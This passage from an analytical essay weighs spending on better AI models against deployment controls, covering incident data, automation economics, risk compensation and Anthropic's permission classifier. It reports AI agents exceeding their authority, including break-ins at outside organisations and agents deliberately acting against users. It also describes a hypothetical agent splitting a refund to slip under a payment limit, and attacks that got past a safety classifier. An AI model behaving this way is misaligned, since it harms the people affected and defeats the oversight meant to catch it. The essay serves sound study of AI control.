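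OpenAI could in principle have released the model with tighter restrictions, since permissions and spending limits are meant for models that exceed their authority. But OpenAI doesn't control how much access each customer gives an agent, and some would have given it far too much. A developer in that position has a good reason to spend its next dollar on improving the model, even if a careful customer could have used it safely.

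This was also a case where testing worked, because OpenAI found the problem before any customer did. It has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. Too little is public about the shelved model to tell how much of the problem OpenAI fixed through training and how much through restrictions.

### Failures that nobody reports

A list of accidents can't show whether better controls or a better system would have been the cheaper remedy. When a failure causes harm, the existing controls did not stop it, so an investigator can always point to one that was absent or too weak. This can easily make controls look like the missing investment, but a better system would also have prevented the harm, since every case began with a system failure.

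Public incident records leave out most failures that controls stop and all those that better training prevents. Suppose one group of companies has strong controls and 1,000 failures a year, 5% of which cause harm. Another group has better models but weak controls, and 85% of its 200 failures cause harm. A database of every harmful failure would contain 50 cases from the first group and 170 from the second, so weak controls would look like the main problem. But if the group with better models made ten times as many decisions, it would have only about a third as many harmful failures per decision.

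Many harmful failures also go unnoticed. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations that Claude had broken into, and neither had detected the break-in. The earliest break-in was in April, and Anthropic found them only because OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted it to look.

Developers have better records than the public does. The Decoder reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for a study published in May 2026, which documented 44 incidents of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions. The study provides much more information than news reports do, but a list of incidents doesn't show how many similar attempts the companies' controls stopped.

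Srivastava and Sah recognise that incident databases favour highly visible events. They suggest calculating how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain away a link between automation and harm. For example, if highly automated systems caused harm three times as often, a factor such as a company's willingness to take risks would have to be associated with both automation and harm by a ratio of at least 5.4. This helps check whether differences between companies could explain the link, but it can't recover unreported incidents.

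They also propose collecting more than 500 incidents, at least 75 of them from systems with little automation, along with the number of systems in use and the failures that people caught in time. Aviation already has a confidential system for reporting near misses. Anthropic's review came closer to this proposal than most, because it covered all 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found break-ins in about one run in 23,500, but did not report how many other attempts controls stopped.

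## Does spending on one change the need for the other?

A firm that installs a better model often changes how it uses the model. A bank may stop using reviewers once its lending system makes fewer mistakes, and a shop that trusts its refund agent may raise the agent's limit. If the level of automation stays fixed, better models and deployment controls are substitutes, because each leaves less harm for the other to prevent. But if the firm can change the level of automation, a better model can lead to more harm, and each kind of spending can make the other more valuable.

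### How much should a firm automate?

Srivastava and Sah add together the cost of running the system, the cost of human oversight and the expected loss. More automation lowers the first two costs but raises q. The firm should automate until the next step adds as much expected loss as it saves in human work and other costs.

When a model fails less often, each step adds less expected loss, so the best level of automation rises. Srivastava and Sah derive this result, but it is in tension with what they call the main analytical value of their framework, that an organisation can invest in p or q independently. If a firm pays to lower p, it then has a reason to accept a higher q.

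Suppose the bank in the credit-underwriting example buys a model that fails on 1% of applications instead of 3%, and then drops its reviewers:

| | Failure rate (p) | Chance of harm after a failure (q) | Expected loss per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, with review | 3% | 0.15 | $225 |
| New model, with review | 1% | 0.15 | $75 |
| New model, without review | 1% | 0.85 | $425 |

The new model fails a third as often as the old one, but the bank's expected loss nearly doubles. The bank would be worse off than before the upgrade for any q above 0.45.

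Under Srivastava and Sah's own rule, the bank should keep its reviewers until the failure rate falls below about 0.29%. Review costs the bank $100 per application and would still prevent $350 of expected loss.

The decision changes if the bank bears only a quarter of the losses. Review is then worth $262.50 per application to the bank with the old model but only $87.50 with the new one, so the bank saves money by dropping review. The bank ends up $50 per application better off than before the upgrade, while everyone else loses an extra $150.

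The rebound also depends on what share of harmful failures the reviewers caught. If they caught only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, q was already about 0.73, and expected loss would fall from about $1,100 to $425 even without review.

Firms can also automate by degrees. Suppose human work costs $600 per decision at an automation level of zero and falls steadily to nothing at a level of 1, while q equals the square of the automation level. With severity still at $50,000, the cheapest choices are:

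| Failure rate | Best automation level | q | Expected loss | Human work | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.2 | 0.04 | $60 | $480 | $540 |
| 1% | 0.6 | 0.36 | $180 | $240 | $420 |
| 0.6% | 1 | 1 | $300 | $0 | $300 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 1 | $50 | $0 | $50 |

The firm's total cost falls with every improvement to the model, but expected loss rises until the firm has automated everything. After that, no human work is left to remove, so a better model reduces harm.

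This pattern depends on the assumed curve for q. If people missed half of the harmful failures even at an automation level of zero, q would start at 0.5. If it then rose to 1 in the same way, the improvement from 3% to 1% would reduce expected loss from $870 to $500.

### Choi's deployment paradox

Choi finds that a firm with weak containment may deploy a more capable model less widely. This appears to contradict Srivastava and Sah's result because they mean different things by a "better" model. Srivastava and Sah mean one that fails less often, while Choi means one that produces more value but also gets wider access if controls are immature.

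The damage from a breach in Choi's model is:

**loss = λ × α × θ**

Here α is the scope of deployment. As before, θ is capability, and λ is lower when containment is better. The probability of a breach is α/(α + d), where d is security spending, so wider deployment makes a breach more likely as well as more damaging.

When λθ is above 1, the firm should spend √(λθ) − 1 on security for each unit of deployment. It still expects to lose √(λθ) per unit to breaches, so the security burden is 2√(λθ) − 1 per unit. A small increase in capability adds the same amount to the value of each unit and √(λ/θ) times that amount to the burden, so the burden grows faster than the value when θ is less than λ. If λθ is below 1, the firm spends nothing on security, and the burden grows faster than the value when λ is above 1.

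A more capable model therefore leads the firm to deploy less if λ is above 1 and θ is below λ. With λ and organisational readiness both at 4, the best scope is 2 when capability is 1. It falls to 1 when capability reaches 4, and returns to 2 only when capability reaches 9. A firm with controls this weak should reject any upgrade that raises capability from 1 to less than 9, because it would earn less with the new model. Choi calls this the "sandboxing trap".

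Better containment removes the paradox by bringing λ down to 1 or below, and so does least-privilege access. The profit figures show how much containment can matter:

| Containment | Profit when θ = 1 | Profit when θ = 2 | Gain from the better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (λ = 4) | 2.0 | 0.9 | −1.1 |
| Strong (λ = 1) | 8.0 | 8.7 | +0.7 |

Strong containment turns the upgrade from a loss into a gain. The upgrade also raises the value of strong containment from 6.0 to 7.8. These profit figures exclude the cost of building the containment.

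These results are theoretical and assume particular functional forms. Choi shows that similar reversals can occur with other forms, but says that no existing dataset records whether firms give more capable systems wider authority. His industry figures, which he scales from IBM's estimates of breach costs, only illustrate the theory. At the capability level he chose, healthcare is at the turning point and financial services are past it. Competition could also push firms to adopt an AI model that, according to the theory, they should reject.

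### Do people give better agents more freedom?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use Claude Code, has some of the best data on this question. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of the agent's uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The typical stretch stayed at about 45 seconds, and the longest ones became somewhat shorter after mid-January.

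The growth was smooth, with no jump when Anthropic released a new model. Anthropic therefore thinks that better models are only part of the explanation, and that users also came to trust the agent and gave it more ambitious tasks. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approvals about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, this rose to more than 40%. But users who stay for 750 sessions may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start.

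Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving actions in advance to supervising the agent as it works. That may be reasonable when the agent is editing a program they can restore, but an interruption comes too late if the agent has already sent an email.

Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled from August to December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The rebound theory would predict this, but interventions would also fall if staff watched just as carefully and found fewer mistakes, and we can't tell the two explanations apart from these data.

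Anthropic also found that, among business customers, 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones. A model made these classifications, and Anthropic could not always see what happened later in a customer's system. If the pattern is real, people supervise agents less on complex tasks, where mistakes are probably harder to spot.

Users also remove controls because they find them annoying. Anthropic found that by June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. So part of the growth in autonomy would probably have happened even if the models had not improved.

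A hiring experiment gives better evidence about cause and effect. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each. He gave some of them AI recommendations and randomly varied the quality of the AI. According to the abstract published by Innovation Growth Lab, recruiters with the better AI assessed applications less accurately than those with the worse AI, who spent more time on the résumés and were less likely to accept the AI's choice automatically.

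In this experiment, people checked less even though nobody had changed the system's formal permissions. A bank could therefore keep every approval step after an upgrade and still see q rise. Recruiters choosing between candidates are only loosely comparable to people supervising an agent, so the effect may differ in size. But the bank should at least plant errors again after the upgrade to see whether its reviewers have become less careful.

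### Do good controls encourage riskier use?

People may also take more risks when they have a safety device, an effect economists call risk compensation. In a virtual-reality study described by Medical Xpress (2023), workers did roofing tasks with three levels of protection. With guardrails and a fall-arrest system, they stepped closer to the edge, leaned over it and spent longer exposed to a fall. Risk-taking rose by as much as 55%.

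The equipment may still have made the workers safer overall. If accidents rise in proportion to risk-taking, equipment that prevents more than about 35% of accidents would more than offset a 55% increase in risk-taking. Workers may also take more risks on a virtual roof than on a real one.

Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* (2024) gives a simple model of how far the effect can go. Outsiders do an amount of safety work, S, and an AI developer then chooses how capable a system to deploy, C. The probability of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−C/S). If there is no catastrophe, the developer receives C + k, where k is how much better life without AI is than a catastrophe. The developer's best choice is to deploy nothing if S is below k, and otherwise:

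**C = S − k, which gives a survival probability of e^(−(1 − k/S))**

With k equal to 1, the developer deploys nothing when S is 1, so survival is certain. The probability of survival falls to 61% when S is 2 and to 47% when S is 4. More safety work makes a catastrophe more likely because the developer would not have deployed the system without that work.

The result changes once C reaches a limit. If C can't go above 3, raising S from 4 to 10 increases survival from 47% to 74%. Something similar happened in aviation. If aeroplanes were still as dangerous as the first prototypes, almost nobody would fly, so there would be fewer crashes. But once people were flying regularly, safer aircraft meant fewer crashes per flight.

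The size of the effect therefore depends on how much users are holding back because of the risk. Trammell thinks compensation is usually incomplete, partly because people take time to adjust to a safer system. A well-known 1975 study by Peltzman found that drivers largely offset the benefits of safer cars by driving more dangerously, but many later studies found little or no such effect. The evidence for compensation is apparently stronger in NASCAR racing, perhaps because going slightly faster gains a driver much more there than on an ordinary road.

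Trammell guessed in 2024 that AI developers weren't yet holding back much. That may have changed, since OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026. A safeguard that made such a model acceptable to release would protect its users but also expose them to a model they otherwise wouldn't have had.

Claude Code's classifier is a more everyday example. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that the agent works nine times longer between interruptions with the classifier than under the old default. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, runs three or four sessions at once and left one agent working from 10 p.m. until 5 a.m. He says the classifier made this possible.

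The classifier has probably still reduced harm. In Anthropic's study, it let through 11% of dangerous commands, while human reviewers let through 86%. Users would have to give the agent almost eight times as many chances to do something dangerous to bring total harm back to its old level. Anthropic reports that business users of the classifier submit about 25% more code changes. If dangerous commands also rose by 25%, about 84% fewer would get through than under human review.

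The comparison is rough because users may also choose more dangerous tasks, and longer sessions may produce new kinds of mistakes. The classifier adds little danger for anyone who had already switched off permission checks.

Some users keep stricter controls where a mistake would be serious. According to Vorwerck, the Nuro engineer returns to manual review when the agent comments on colleagues' work, and an engineer at the software company Gusto checks each action by hand when working on live infrastructure. These are customer stories that Anthropic chose to publish, so they don't show how many users are this careful.

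### What controls reveal about the model

A control that blocks a failure can also record it. In one case, someone asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing, and Anthropic's classifier stopped the agent when it tried to use a role with full administrative control. The record contains both the request and the mistake, so a developer could use it to train the next model without anyone having been harmed.

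This feedback makes deployment controls more valuable to a developer that can act on it. A shop that rents its model would have to share its logs with the developer, which may be difficult if they contain customers' details. The logs also omit any failure the control doesn't detect.

Developers also have to be careful about what they reward. If a payment server rejects refunds above $200 and the developer trains the agent only to avoid rejections, the agent may learn to split a wrong $300 refund into two payments of $150. The log would show fewer blocked requests, but the customer would still receive the $300. The developer should judge the new model by whether its refunds follow the policy, and treat the number of blocked requests as only a rough guide.

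Findings about a control can also improve the control. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, gave Anthropic a set of attacks that Anthropic's classifier had missed. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it protects, and Apollo tested it again on attacks Anthropic had not seen. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Overall, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

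### When a new model makes old tests unreliable

Upgrading an agent can make its monitor less reliable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that monitoring signals become harder to keep up to date as models and users change together. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but demanding to maintain, because someone has to configure them for each new capability.

Srivastava's scheme for repeating only the relevant tests after a change uses this table:

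| How much the evidence depends on the changed part | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Somewhat | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Slightly | No effect | No effect | Review |

In his fictional example of a refund agent, a major model update invalidates the one test result that depends critically on the model. The shop then has to treat the claim supported by that result as unresolved and review the agent's authorisation.

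One of Srivastava's rules would also limit the rebound. The shop may use evidence that is due for a retest to keep the agent running until a deadline, but not to give the agent more authority. Under this rule, the shop could not install a better model and raise the refund limit on the same day if the case for the higher limit relied on that evidence.

The scheme has a gap, because many small patches could together change a model as much as one major update. Srivastava leaves each organisation to set its own limit on accumulated changes. He also says nobody has tested whether the method improves decisions.

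If a bank runs 299 tests at $50 each after every model upgrade, it spends about $60,000 a year on tests for four upgrades. That is a reason to prefer controls that don't depend on the model, such as a fixed limit on each loan.

### When does each make the other worth more?

The earlier example of gradual automation can also show when the two kinds of spending support each other. Suppose the firm adds an automatic control that stops the same share of harmful failures at every automation level, and then considers a model that fails on 1.5% of decisions instead of 3%. The table shows how much the better model would save per decision:

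| Share of harm the control lets through | Saving if automation stays at 0.2 | Saving if the firm chooses the cheapest level |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no control) | $30 | $60 |
| 50% | $15 | $120 |
| 20% | $6 | $150 |
| 10% | $3 | $75 |

If the share of work the firm automates is fixed, a stronger control always makes the better model less valuable. But if the firm can choose that share, a control that stops half of the harm doubles the value of the better model, because the firm can use that model for much more of the work. Once the control is strong enough for the firm to automate everything, strengthening it further makes the better model less valuable again.

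In Choi's model, too, strong containment makes a more capable model worth buying, though the exact amounts depend on the assumed curves. This probably applies to a refund agent that handles only a few simple requests. With a reliable payment limit, the shop could let the agent handle more customers, so it would gain more from a better model. If the agent already handles every request, the payment limit and the better model mostly prevent the same losses, so having one reduces the need for the other.

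Human reviewers are more often substitutes for a better model, because automating saves the firm their work. A better model can therefore justify replacing some reviewers with automatic limits, if the limits work.

These savings go to the firm, however, and harm can rise at the same time. With the control that stops half of the harm, the firm responds to the better model by raising its automation level from 0.4 to 0.8. Its total cost falls by $120 per decision, but expected loss doubles from $120 to $240. The upgrade would also reduce harm only if the firm kept automation below about 0.57, even though a higher level would be cheaper.
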